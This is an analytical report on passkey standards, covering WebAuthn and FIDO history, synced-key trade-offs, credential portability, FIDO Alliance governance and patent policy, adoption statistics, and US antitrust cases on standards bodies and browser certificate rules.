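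Google, Microsoft and Mozilla committed to WebAuthn in April 2018, according to Biometric Update's *Facebook appointed to FIDO Alliance Board of Directors*. It became an official web standard in March 2019. By then it worked in Windows 10, Android, Chrome, Firefox and Edge, but Apple's Safari had it only in preview, as Biometric Update's *Biometric login with WebAuthn online authentication standard gets final W3C approval* reported. This was a serious gap because every iPhone browser had to use Apple's engine, so no other company could add WebAuthn to browsers there.

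Apple joined the FIDO Alliance's board in February 2020. Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's executive director, told SecurityWeek that all the major platform providers were now working together on its board. Websites could expect FIDO sign-in to work for nearly all their visitors, but people still had little reason to prefer it to a password they already had.

### The lost phone

Before passkeys, a private key normally stayed on the device that made it. This was good for security because nobody could copy the key, but users had to register every device with every site. Someone with three devices and 40 accounts would have to do this 120 times, and another 40 times after buying a new phone. Someone who lost their only registered device needed another way in, so sites kept their passwords and recovery emails, which attackers could also use.

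Apple was the first large platform maker to show an alternative publicly. It gave developers a preview in 2021, according to MacStories' *Apple, Google, and Microsoft Announce Their Commitment to Expand Standard-Based Passwordless Sign-Ins*. On 5 May 2022, Apple, Google and Microsoft announced a joint plan, set out in the FIDO Alliance's *Faster, easier and more secure sign-ins will be available to consumers* (2022). People would be able to use their passkeys on many of their devices, including new ones, without registering again at every site. They could also use a phone to sign in on a nearby computer, whichever company made the computer's software. The phone and the computer use Bluetooth to check that they are close together, so a distant attacker can't pose as the computer.

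Apple released its version that autumn with iOS 16 and macOS Ventura. A user who lost a phone could now recover their passkeys by signing in to the same Apple account on a new one. Websites could offer passkeys without keeping passwords as a backup, which had been impractical for most consumer sites.

Apple, Google and Microsoft led the development of passkey syncing, and the formal standard came later. The W3C published WebAuthn Level 3 on 25 August 2026, more than five years after Level 2. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026) describes Level 3 as ratifying behaviour that browsers had shipped since 2024. Similarly, Apple imposed a 398-day limit on certificate lifetimes in 2020, and the CA/Browser Forum then copied it into its rules. Syncing met less resistance because it mostly saved people work, while shorter certificates made more work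 for website owners.

### What syncing gave up

A synced passkey resists phishing as well as a device-bound one does, but syncing changes who can get hold of the key. SlashID's *Passkeys deepdive* argues that a passkey copied through iCloud is only as strong as Apple's iCloud account recovery process. SlashID also objected that iOS 16 made it impossible to create device-bound keys, and that sites could no longer use attestation to check what kind of device held the key. SlashID sells sign-in software, so it has a commercial interest, but its description of the trade-off is sound. Someone who takes over the platform account and gets past its recovery checks could obtain the keys to every site at once.

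For an ordinary shopping or social media account, this is still a worthwhile trade-off. Most such sites already let anyone who controls a user's email account reset the password, and that email account is often run by Google, Apple or Microsoft, so the sites relied on the same few companies before passkeys existed. A bank or an employer may have had stricter reset rules, and it has more to lose.

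Some participants in the W3C's discussions expected this. Miller (2022) pointed out that WebAuthn credentials had always been device-bound before passkeys, and that the specification described them that way in several places. He agreed with a participant who argued that some sites could not accept keys from a cloud service whose security they could not judge.

The proposed remedy was a second key that never left the device. The synced passkey would sign as usual and the second key would add its own signature, so a bank could recognise a customer's usual phone and run extra checks when the passkey was used on a new one. But browsers and devices did not have to support this feature. In the thread *devciePubKey extension MUST be supported if passkey is supported*, one participant asked whether sites should just accept passkeys and stop worrying about it. Another mostly agreed, and thought it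 was too late to change course.

A more elaborate version followed in 2023. Adam Langley of Google explained that if a provider promised to move a passkey only between devices it had checked itself, users could never take the passkey to a different provider, and independent password managers would be shut out. The new version was meant to avoid this by using a separate device key to show the site which device was in use, leaving the passkey free to move. According to Corbado, which sells passkey software, the W3C group dropped this version in August 2024 because it was too complex, had too little support and offered unclear value. Work on a successor has continued under other names.

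Under WebAuthn Level 3, the authenticator indicates at each sign-in whether the passkey can be backed up and whether it has been. A site can use this information to decide whether to ask for more proof of identity or when a customer no longer needs a password. Without attestation, however, the site cannot verify the information.

Device-bound passkeys remain in use mainly at work. In one of the W3C's examples, an employer mails a new employee a security key with a device-bound passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN separately. Losing the key is less serious here because the employer knows who its staff are and can send a replacement. A free website with millions of users has no comparable way to check the identity of someone who says they have lost their key.

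### Lock-in and the credential exchange

Syncing between Apple devices helped people who stayed with Apple, but not those who wanted to leave. Someone with 40 passkeys in Apple's system would have had to create them again one by one. In the Hacker News discussion of *Passkeys*, a critical blog post from 2024, one user wrote, "I'm not touching passkeys until they let me export them," and called the arrangement "a platform lock-in".

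Others in the thread disagreed. One user had just exported a passkey from 1Password, including the private key, but didn't know whether any other program could import it. Another replied that the technology was originally meant to lock credentials to a device, and that wanting to export them ran "kind of counter to that". This objection is partly right, since a user who can export a key can also be tricked into giving it to a thief. But it was much weaker by 2024, because Apple was already copying keys between devices through its own cloud, and the remaining question was whether users could move them to a rival's cloud.

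The FIDO Alliance responded by publishing two specifications as working drafts in October 2024. According to the Alliance, they came from a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, as well as independent password managers such as 1Password, Bitwarden and Dashlane. The Credential Exchange Format defines how to write down a passkey, password or note so that another program can read it, and the Credential Exchange Protocol defines how to encrypt the data and send it from one provider to another (Delitz, 2025, *WebAuthn Credential Exchange Protocol (CXP) & Format (CXF)*).

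Bitwarden's *Security vendors join forces to make passkeys more portable for everyone* presents the project as a way to avoid lock-in and improve security. Password managers had often exported everything to an unencrypted file, which anyone who found it could read.

The format reached the review stage in March 2025, and the FIDO Alliance approved it that August. Apple built import and export into its version 26 operating systems, according to Mobile ID World's *Apple introduces cross platform passkey import export features across operating systems*. Biometric Update's *Bitwarden among first to implement FIDO Credential Exchange standards on iOS 26* describes transfers in both directions between Apple's password app and Bitwarden. Google has since added import and export on phones with Android 14 or later.

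The transfer protocol has taken longer. According to 1Password, people could move passkeys only between two apps on the same device while the protocol was unfinished. An iPhone owner can still take passkeys to Android by exporting them to an independent password manager on the iPhone, then opening the same manager on the new phone, but only if the manager supports the format. In 2026 a customer of Proton Pass, another password manager, was still asking for this support in *Support FIDO Credential Exchange Format (CXF/CXP) for Cross-Manager Passkey Import and Export*, and called its absence "a major roadblock".

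The criticism that passkeys lock users in was largely fair in 2022 but is now much weaker, at least for people whose apps support the new transfer specifications. Apple and Google both helped write those specifications, which make it easier for users to leave either company. Perhaps the companies expected more people to adopt passkeys if users knew they could move them. The FIDO Alliance lists faster adoption among its reasons for the project.

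### Who votes, and who can stop a feature

The FIDO Alliance has four levels of membership. The rights in the table come from the FIDO Alliance's *Become a Member* page.

| Level | Votes on the board | Votes in working groups | May join any working group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sponsor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Government | No | No | Yes |
| Associate | No | No | No |

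Associate members paid $3,250 a year in 2026 if they had up to 100 employees and $18,000 if they had more. In 2023 the same memberships cost $2,750 and $16,500, according to an earlier FIDO Alliance page. A sponsor can apply for a board seat after six months of active work in the alliance's groups, so gaining influence takes staff time as well as money.

Working groups write the specifications. Under the FIDO Alliance's membership agreement (2020), a group adopts a first draft by a simple majority, and needs 66% of the votes cast to send it to all members for review. After the review, the board has 45 days to vote on it. Approval takes 66% of all board members entitled to vote, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. In the CA/Browser Forum, an abstention makes a ballot easier to pass.

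The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Leadership* page lists board members from 45 companies. If all of them are entitled to vote, a specification needs 30 yes votes, and 16 companies can block it by abstaining. Apple, Google and Microsoft have one vote each, the same as Visa, TikTok or the drugstore chain CVS. They have a larger share of the seven-seat executive council, where Google holds the presidency, Apple the vice-presidency and Microsoft an ordinary seat. The council has certain legal powers over the corporation, but only the full board can approve specifications.

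Formally, the three platform companies can neither pass nor block anything by themselves, but they have a different kind of power in practice, because websites can't use a feature that no browser supports. *Passkeys* (2024), whose author worked on an open-source WebAuthn library, gives an example. Some high-security sites accept only certain models of security key. One proposed feature would have let the browser filter out the others, so that users didn't register a key that the site would then reject. *Passkeys* says the W3C group removed the feature "because Chrome never implemented it", and treats this as a warning that the standard was less open than people had hoped.

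The W3C requires working software because a standard that nobody has built may turn out not to work. Before WebAuthn Level 3 could advance, its editors had to show two browser implementations of each new feature, according to W3C's *CR Request for Web Authentication Level 3*. Only three companies, Google, Apple and Mozilla, develop the engines behind nearly all browsers. If two of them aren't interested in a feature, it can't meet that test, however many banks and key makers want it, and neither company has to vote against it or explain why.

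### Patent promises

A free standard is not much use if somebody can later demand payment for a patent it relies on. Until the end of 2019, every member of the FIDO Alliance promised not to sue over patents that the Alliance's approved specifications required. For specifications approved since then, only companies that join the technical working group or contribute text make a promise, according to the Alliance's *New Patent Policy FAQ* (2020). They agree to license the necessary patents for free to anyone in the world, member or not.

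According to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO IPR Summary* (2020), the promise lasts for the life of the patent and binds later owners, even if the company leaves the alliance. A company can keep a patent out of the promise by naming it within 90 days of the review draft. A separate group then looks for a way around the excluded patent. Licence-holders can use the patents free only in complete implementations of the specification, which discourages companies from taking the parts they like and building something incompatible.

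These terms let users of the standard free-ride but try to stop the companies that write it from doing so. A company that helps write a specification can't steer it towards its own patent and then charge royalties, unless it declares the patent in time. But a member that stays out of the working group now makes no promise about its patents, so it could learn what was coming from the review drafts and later ask for royalties. The FIDO Alliance limits this risk by requiring members to disclose, when asked, any relevant patents they know of. It also closed working-group sessions to members outside the group, so that an outsider's patented idea couldn't enter a draft unnoticed. Companies that aren't members don't have to disclose anything.

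The older rule protected users better, but it was demanding for a company with thousands of patents, which had to make promises about specifications its engineers had never worked on. The narrower rule took effect on 1 January 2020, and Apple's membership became public the following month. The change may have made joining easier for Apple, though the timing doesn't prove it. If so, giving up some patent protection helped the alliance recruit the company whose support it most needed.

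### What members get for their money

Websites can use passkeys without joining or paying the FIDO Alliance, so members need other reasons to pay for writing the standards. The Alliance offers them several benefits that it can withhold from outsiders.

Companies in a working group see drafts early and may build and test products from them, although they can't distribute those products until the specification is final. A maker of security keys or sign-in software can therefore have a product ready before competitors have studied the text. Members also get publicity. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Co Marketing Prospectus 2026* (2026) offers them sponsorship of its October conference for $4,000 to $42,000.

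Certification is probably worth more to companies that sell to other businesses. The FIDO Alliance tests products against its specifications and licenses a trademark to those that pass. It reports that businesses around the world require certified products when they invite bids. Members pay less for testing and for using the mark. In terms of club theory, the label works because customers ask for it and a company can't claim it without passing. Few consumers know the mark, so it has less influence on whether a website offers passkeys.

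Certification also differs from the annual audit of a certificate authority because it covers a product's design, not how a website uses the product. A site can use certified software and still have a recovery process that sends a new password to anyone who tells a plausible story, and the FIDO Alliance cannot stop it.

Companies with something to sell or protect bear most of the costs. Yubico sells more security keys when more sites accept them, PayPal and the banks lose less to fraud, and Apple and Google make their devices more useful.

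## Who uses passkeys: experiments, interviews and surveys

Billions of passkeys are in use, but a passkey makes an account much safer only if the website also disables less secure ways of getting into it. Several kinds of study have found that people sign in faster and more successfully with passkeys. But most sign-ins at large sites that accept passkeys still use another method, and hardly any published figures show whether attackers now take over fewer accounts.

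### An enabled passkey and a protected account

A website that adds passkeys can still accept passwords, which lets a thief with a list of leaked passwords try them without contacting the user. Also requiring a code sent by text message stops most of these attempts. The code is much less effective against phishing, because a fake page can collect it too.

Suppose 36 of a shop's 100 customers have enabled a passkey, but the shop still accepts everyone's password. An attacker who gets a customer's password can open that customer's account, even if the customer has enabled a passkey. The 36 are somewhat safer than before because they type their passwords less often and so have fewer chances to give them away. But they are fully protected against password theft only once the shop stops accepting their passwords, including for account recovery.

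*State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) found that major providers mostly offer passkeys alongside passwords and codes.

### Experiments and company trials

The first large trial took place at Google, before passkeys had that name. *Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, 2016) describes a two-year deployment of security keys that began with Google's own staff. Signing in with a key was faster than typing a one-time code and failed less often. But an online shop can't replace lost keys as easily as an employer can.

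For *Is FIDO2 the Kingslayer of User Authentication?* (2020), Lyastani, Schilling and colleagues brought 94 people into a laboratory, where some signed in with a password and others with a security key alone. The participants were willing to give up passwords for a key, but they worried about losing it. Synced passkeys have since removed much of that worry.

A newer experiment, *SSH-Passkeys* (2025), tested passkeys for remote login to servers, which administrators usually do with key pairs they create and install by hand. One group of 20 used passkeys and another group of 20 used ordinary keys. Eighteen of the passkey users finished in time without making a critical error, but only two of the others did, even though half of that group looked for outside help seven times or more. The passkey procedure was also about four times faster. The gap in success rates is too large to be due to chance,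 even with only 40 people. However, the researchers were testing their own design against a very awkward procedure, so the improvement on an ordinary website would probably be smaller.

Companies have published larger but less controlled comparisons. According to Google's *Password manager Dashlane sees 70% increase in conversion rate*, Dashlane's users were 70% more likely to complete a sign-in when offered a passkey than when offered a password.

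The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) combines confidential figures from nine of its members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and TikTok. On average, 93% of their accounts could use a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of all sign-ins used one. If passkey holders sign in about as often as everyone else, they use passkeys for roughly 72% of their sign-ins.

Passkey sign-ins in the index took 8.5 seconds and succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 31.2 seconds and 63% for other methods. Having fewer failed sign-ins is a good reason for a shop to want passkeys.

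These differences probably overstate the benefit to a typical user. The other methods include emailed codes, text messages and buttons such as "Sign in with Google", so the comparison is not with a password that a browser fills in. People also choose whether to set up a passkey, and those who do may be better with technology. Some failed attempts may have come from attackers whom the site was right to turn away.

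The index also reports that help-desk incidents fell by "up to" 81%. The FIDO Alliance omitted "up to" from its press release, which makes the best result look typical. In the 2026 edition, the Alliance says passkeys have moved "from deployment to adoption".

### Why companies hold back

Some companies have not adopted passkeys, even though they make sign-in faster. In *Why Aren't We Using Passkeys?*, Lassak, Pan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 28 people, including security chiefs, managers responsible for sign-in and FIDO2 experts. Only some of their companies had deployed passwordless sign-in. They described obstacles including account recovery, extra work for users, technical problems, regulation and company culture. The interviews can explain a company's decision in detail, but 28 people are too few to show how common each obstacle is.

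In a later survey for the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), Sapio Research questioned 1,400 people involved in sign-in decisions at organisations with at least 500 employees. The 1,011 whose organisations still used passwords to some extent gave their main reason for not moving further away from them. Three answers tied at 16%: the current system was good enough, old software might not be compatible, and restoring access might be difficult.

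Of all respondents, 89% were confident that they could restore an employee's access, so recovery may worry companies more before deployment than after it. Among those who reported technical or recovery barriers, 39% were concerned that employees could export synced passkeys, although this portability addresses consumers' complaints about lock-in.

Knowing about passkeys isn't enough to make people use them at work. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of security professionals by Yubico and Okta, which sells sign-in software. Although 87% of them knew about passkeys, 43% still logged in to work with a password. An employee can't use a passkey if the employer's systems don't accept it.

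### Websites that accept passkeys

Bhardwaj and Sastry made the most thorough independent count of websites that support passkeys. Their program took a March 2025 list of the 100,000 most popular sites, tried to open each site's login page in a real browser and looked for signs of passkey support, such as buttons, calls to the browser's passkey functions and known pieces of software. It reached 78,198 sites and found support on 9,397 of them, or 12%, though they report 11.3%.

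Popular sites were more likely to accept passkeys. The shares below are approximate and follow from the study's counts of sites in each group.

| Popularity rank | Share of reached sites with passkey support |
| --- | --- |
| 1–1,000 | 26% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 19% |
| 10,001–50,000 | 16% |
| 50,001–100,000 | 8% |

These figures include sites that don't handle passkeys themselves. A visitor to a site with a "Sign in with Google" button can use a passkey at Google and then enter the site, which Bhardwaj and Sastry counted as indirect support. Three-quarters of the sites they counted offered Google sign-in, and indirect support was more common than a site's own passkey system. A site's operator can't tell whether a visitor used a passkey or a password at Google.

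The program also missed 20 of the 163 sites on a public list of passkey supporters. Some of these showed the option only after a visitor had created an account, and some offered it only in a mobile app. A random check of 200 less popular sites found three that the program had missed and two that it had wrongly included.

Passkey support is much more common among the best-known services. Scott Helme, the campaigner for shorter certificate lifetimes, set up a website in 2026 to shame companies that don't offer passkeys. According to SC Media's *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (2026), the site lists one in four major services, including Netflix and Spotify. Instagram is on the list because it offers passkeys only through a linked Facebook account.

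### The 5 billion estimate and the consumer survey

The FIDO Alliance's estimate of the number of passkeys in use rose from 3 billion in October 2025 (Mobile ID World, *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use*) to more than 4 billion early in 2026 (Biometric Update, *FIDO's Andrew Shikiar predicts the triumph of wallets in 2026*) and 5 billion in May.

The FIDO Alliance (2026) says it calculates the total from public information and its internal data on deployments. It gives no breakdown by company and no definition of "active use", so outsiders can't check the number. The estimate also counts passkeys rather than people, so someone with passkeys at ten websites adds ten to the total, even if all ten sites still accept a password.

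The size of the estimate is plausible. GadgetBond's *Amazon expands passkey support across its apps and browsers* (2026) reports that more than 500 million Amazon customers use passwordless sign-in.

The Alliance's consumer survey, conducted by Sapio Research in April 2026, covered 11,000 adults in ten countries. Ninety per cent knew of passkeys, 75% had enabled one on at least some accounts, and 49% said they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time. The stated margin of error of 0.9 percentage points accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, not for people who never answer online surveys or who misunderstand the question.

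Some respondents likely misunderstood what a passkey is. About 40% said they had enabled passkeys on most of their apps and accounts, but a scan a year earlier found that only 12% of popular websites supported them. The time difference may explain part of this gap, as may people holding most of their accounts with large services, but probably not all of it. A fingerprint or face scan can also unlock a saved password, and many people may mistake that for using a passkey.

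Sapio's sample doesn't represent the world's population. Sapio surveyed 2,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in each of nine other countries, so Singapore counted as much as India. All respondents regularly signed in to online services. Shamas nevertheless described the 49% who regularly use passkeys as nearly half the world's population.

Comparisons with the previous year are also unreliable. BetaNews' *Research confirms consumers are turning to passkeys to protect their accounts* reports that 74% of respondents knew of passkeys in 2025 and 69% had enabled one. But that survey covered only five countries, according to Identity Week's *FIDO Alliance champions widespread passkey adoption on World Passkey Day 2025* (2025). It did not include India, where 88% had enabled a passkey in 2026.

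The Alliance's survey is reasonable evidence that passkeys are now familiar to regular internet users in these countries. The Alliance exists to promote passkeys, but it published several unflattering results. Records of sign-ins better show how much people use passkeys.

### How often people still use passwords

Dashlane, which sells a password manager, publishes such records. Muncaster's *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (2026) reports that Dashlane users made 2.5 million passkey sign-ins a month in 2026. SC Media's *Passkey use doubles year over year* gives the 2025 figure as 1.3 million. The share of users who had stored at least one passkey rose from 40% to 57%.

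Even so, passkeys accounted for a minority of these users' logins at large sites between July 2025 and June 2026.

| Site | Share of Dashlane users' logins made with a passkey |
| --- | --- |
| Google | 28% |
| PayPal | 18% |
| Amazon | 17% |
| eBay | 8% |

People who pay for a password manager aren't typical. They may be more interested in security than most, but they have less reason to switch to passkeys, because the software already fills in their passwords. Dashlane's data cover only the passkeys it manages, so they may miss sign-ins with passkeys its users keep with Apple or Google. Still, Dashlane's 28% for Google is close to the 26% in the Passkey Index, which comes from the websites' own data.

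Passwords also remain common at work. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 68% of organisations had deployed passkeys for employees or were deploying or testing them. But 57% of organisations still mainly used passwords, alone or with a code or app, while only 30% mainly used passkeys and 12% smart cards or certificates. The report's summary applies the 57% to organisations that have already deployed passkeys, although the question covered all 1,400 organisations surveyed.

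### Large platforms and small sites

A few large companies account for most of the passkey logins that Dashlane records. Google made passkeys the default for personal accounts in 2023. Techlicious reports that Dashlane users' passkey logins to Google more than tripled in the year to 2025 and made up about half of all passkey logins Dashlane recorded. Amazon's share was 39.9%, according to Help Net Security's *Passwordless adoption moves from hype to habit*. Dashlane left Google out of its main ranking, so if Amazon's share also excludes Google, the two companies together had about 70% of all the logins.

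A large shop or platform has good reasons to invest in passkeys, because it can spread the engineering cost over millions of customers, and even a small drop in fraud, failed purchases or help-desk calls saves it a lot of money. Bhardwaj and Sastry found passkey support at 312 of 847 banking and financial sites, or 37%, three times the overall rate. A streaming service loses less when an intruder gets into an account, which may be one reason Netflix and Spotify have been slower to adopt passkeys.

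A small site has to do much of the same engineering work for far fewer customers, and it also needs a safe way to help people who lose access. The cheapest solution is often a "Sign in with Google" button. The small site free-rides on Google's work, though Google also gains because its accounts become more useful. But a thief who takes over a Google account can enter every site that relies on it.

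Large platforms also influence which kind of passkey people use. Corbado, quoted in Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication*, argues that Apple and Google push consumers towards synced passkeys, and that this helps explain why fewer than 5% of bank customers activate device-bound ones. Another possible reason is that many customers prefer not to carry another device.

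### Public services and mandates

Governments can encourage passkeys by accepting them on their own websites. In September 2026, the UK began offering them to the more than 23 million users of GOV.UK One Login (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*). That month, Singapore extended them to Android users of Singpass, its national digital identity (Liang, 2026, *Singapore expands Singpass passkeys to Android users*). Millions of people could learn to use a passkey through these services, including some who rarely shop online.

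A regulator can go further because it has power over the companies it supervises. Mobile ID World mentions a mandate from the Philippine central bank for 2026. The effect of such a rule depends on its wording. A bank could comply with a requirement to offer passkeys even if few customers used them. A ban on passwords and text-message codes would stop attackers from exploiting those methods, but the bank would then need a better way to help customers who lose their phones.

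A company can also impose a deadline on its own users. Muncaster reports that LY Corporation will require passkeys at Yahoo Japan by spring 2027, and that few other companies have gone this far. A compulsory switch may drive away some customers, so a company with close competitors has reason to let them go first, unless a mandate covers the whole industry.

### Fewer stolen accounts?

The best evidence that security keys prevent account takeovers comes from Google, which began requiring its employees to use them in early 2017. In 2018, Google told the security journalist Brian Krebs that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since then. That record is impressive, but Google reported it itself and had other defences too. Its employees also used physical keys, so the result may not apply to consumers who have a synced passkey and an old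 password.

Evidence about consumers is much weaker. The 2025 Passkey Index covers speed, success and help-desk calls but gives no figure for stolen accounts. In the 2026 workplace survey, 32% of the 945 organisations that had begun a rollout reported fewer phishing incidents. That figure doesn't show how large the drop was, and the survey had no comparison group. The survey report's summary lists "35% reductions in helpdesk costs" among the results, but 35% is the share of organisations that reported fewer requests to reset passwords.

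Among consumers, 33% said that someone had broken into one of their accounts in the past year or that they had received notice of a data breach. The published results don't separate passkey users from others, so they don't show whether passkey users had fewer of these problems. Comparing countries doesn't show this either. India had one of the highest rates of passkey use and also the highest rate of reported break-ins and breach notices, at 49%, but people there may face more attacks for other reasons.

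Laboratory studies can't fill this gap because takeovers are too rare. Suppose that attackers take over one account in 1,000 each year and that passkeys halve the rate. In a year-long trial with 10,000 people in each group, the expected number of takeovers would be ten without passkeys and five with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 people in each group, the expected numbers would be 100 and 50, which would be convincing.

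Only a large service has that many users, and it could run the trial by choosing at random which accounts switch to passkeys alone first. A simpler option is for LY Corporation to publish the number of takeovers per million accounts before and after Yahoo Japan's deadline, along with how the attackers got in. This would show whether attackers had moved from using stolen passwords to tricking the recovery process.

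## What antitrust law lets rivals agree

When CA/Browser Forum members vote on how long a certificate may last, competitors are jointly deciding a feature of the product they sell. Antitrust law in the United States and Europe usually allows this if the process is open and the rule improves the product. Courts are much less tolerant when rivals agree to shut out a competitor or hold back their own products, and under US law safety is a weak defense. In September 2026, consumers sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down.

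### Two tests for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They use two main tests to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

The per se rule covers agreements that almost always harm competition, such as those to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement existed, the firms can't defend it by showing that their prices were fair or that their motives were good.

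Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which looks at their effect on competition. A certificate authority that sued over the 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes would first have to show that the limit substantially harmed competition, perhaps by driving small authorities out of the market. The CA/Browser Forum's members would then have to show a benefit to competition, for example that shorter lifetimes make certificates more reliable and therefore a better product. If they did, the authority could still win by showing that a milder rule, such as a 100-day limit, would achieve the same benefit. Plaintiffs usually fail at the first step, so the court's choice of test often decides the case.

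A private plaintiff that wins can collect three times its losses, plus legal fees, and the government can prosecute clear cartels as crimes. Company lawyers therefore have reason to be cautious even about an agreement that a court would probably uphold.

### Seals of approval, expulsions and packed meetings

The Supreme Court case closest to the certificate system is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and rival burner makers, had twice refused to approve a small company's ceramic burner for gas heating. The company, Radiant Burners, alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that the utilities would not supply gas to anyone using an unapproved burner. Lower courts dismissed the case because the company had not shown harm to the public. The Supreme Court revived it without deciding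 whether the allegations were true, holding that a joint refusal to supply gas would be unlawful per se if they were.

Browser makers are in roughly the same position as the gas utilities, and certificate authorities help write the rules that their competitors have to meet. The two situations differ legally because the Baseline Requirements are public and mostly objective, and each browser maker decides for itself which authorities to trust.

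Not every exclusion counts as a boycott of this kind. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops in the north-western United States had expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative's warehouse but no longer received a share of the profits. The Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule because Pacific had not shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something a shop needed to compete. The lack of a hearing did not determine whether the expulsion broke antitrust law.

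By this reasoning, the CA/Browser Forum could probably expel a certificate authority with little legal risk, because the authority would lose its vote but could still sell certificates. The main browser makers would run a far greater legal risk if they jointly removed the same authority from their lists of trusted authorities, because no authority can sell certificates to public websites unless those browsers trust it.

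A standards body may also have to pay damages for what its volunteers do. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) involved a new company, Hydrolevel, that sold a device to cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer sat on the committee that interpreted the society's safety code. His company sent the society a question about the code, and the committee's chairman, who had helped plan the question, drafted the reply. It suggested that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe, and the manufacturer's sales staff used the reply to discourage customers from buying one. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though its leaders had not approved the scheme and it had gained nothing. The Court reasoned that liability would encourage standards bodies to supervise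 the people who speak for them.

The CA/Browser Forum avoids some of this danger because it doesn't rule on whether anyone has broken its requirements. The FIDO Alliance is more exposed because it certifies products in its own name and has assets a plaintiff could pursue.

Competitors can also misuse a vote. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a proposal to let builders run electrical wires through plastic pipes instead of steel ones. An expert panel of the National Fire Protection Association had approved the change to its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Before the 1980 annual meeting, steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

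A jury awarded the plastic-pipe maker $3.8 million, before the damages were tripled. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipes, argued that it had in effect been lobbying the governments that would adopt the code, and the law protects lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the campaign took place inside a private association whose members had an economic interest in the result. It also said that private standards can benefit competition when they rest on expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the outcome.

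This tactic would be difficult at the CA/Browser Forum. Only organisations vote there, and a member's affiliates get no separate vote, so a company couldn't win by enrolling its sales staff. However, the Forum adopts its rules by the votes of interested parties rather than on the advice of a neutral panel.

### Why safety alone is a weak defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the hardest of these cases for anyone who wants companies to agree on safety. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public.

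The Supreme Court rejected this argument without deciding whether price competition made buildings less safe. It held that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Many products can be dangerous, and the judges thought that an exception for all of them would in effect repeal the Sherman Act. If competition in some industry threatens the public, limiting it is up to Congress.

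Security standards can still pass this test, because their supporters can argue that the standards improve the product. A rule that certificate authorities must recheck every ten days who controls a domain makes certificates more reliable for website owners and visitors, and the authorities can keep competing on price and service. Firms cannot defend an agreement by arguing that customers would be better off if the firms competed less. An agreement to launch no new products for a year because haste leads to mistakes would depend on that argument, so it would fail even if everyone involved believed the argument and it were true.

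### Deciding alone and deciding together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Under *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a company acting alone is generally free to choose whom it deals with. Apple therefore took less legal risk when it imposed the 398-day limit on its own in 2020 than it would have taken by agreeing with Google and Mozilla to block certificates with longer lifetimes. A root program likewise takes less risk if it decides on its own to distrust a certificate authority.

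Several firms may reach the same decision without breaking the law. When all four root programs blocked eMudhra's intermediates within a few days in October 2026, each had an obvious reason to act whatever the others did, because anyone could work out the private keys. An agreement would be easier to infer if browser makers had settled on a date in private calls, or if blocking an authority made business sense for each of them only if the others did the same. Public incident reports help because they let each company point to its own reasons.

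A company can face antitrust claims even when it acts alone. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by improper means, and Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. Google makes the most widely used browser and also runs a certificate authority. If it distrusted a rival authority on thin evidence, it might face a claim under either law.

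A committee of browser makers that heard evidence and allowed appeals might treat an accused certificate authority more fairly than Google acting alone. But the committee's members would risk a boycott claim, a risk Google avoids by deciding alone. Antitrust law therefore gives browser makers one reason to keep these decisions separate, which leaves each of them with a great deal of power.

### How the two consortia protect themselves

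The antitrust statement that opens face-to-face meetings of the CA/Browser Forum lists five subjects that participants agree not to discuss:

- prices, the formulas behind them and other terms of sale
- costs and profit margins
- pending or planned services
- customers, and business or marketing plans
- any division of customers, territories or products

Most of these subjects could help competitors fix prices or share out a market, which the per se rule forbids. In 2023, members discussed a proposal to stop reading the full statement at every meeting, according to minutes published by the CA/Browser Forum. Calls now open with a shorter notice that refers people to the antitrust policy, the code of conduct and the intellectual property agreement. *Final Forum Meeting Minutes for 2026-02-26* (Coclin, 2026) lists the notice as the second item of business, after starting the recording.

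Reading out an antitrust statement may stop a careless remark about next year's prices, and it helps members show what they had met to do, but it doesn't make an unlawful rule lawful. Permitted topics can be hard to separate from forbidden ones. In the debates about certificate lifetimes, members had to discuss how quickly customers could automate renewals, which comes close to discussing customers and planned services. They mostly used survey totals, which reveal less than a list of clients would.

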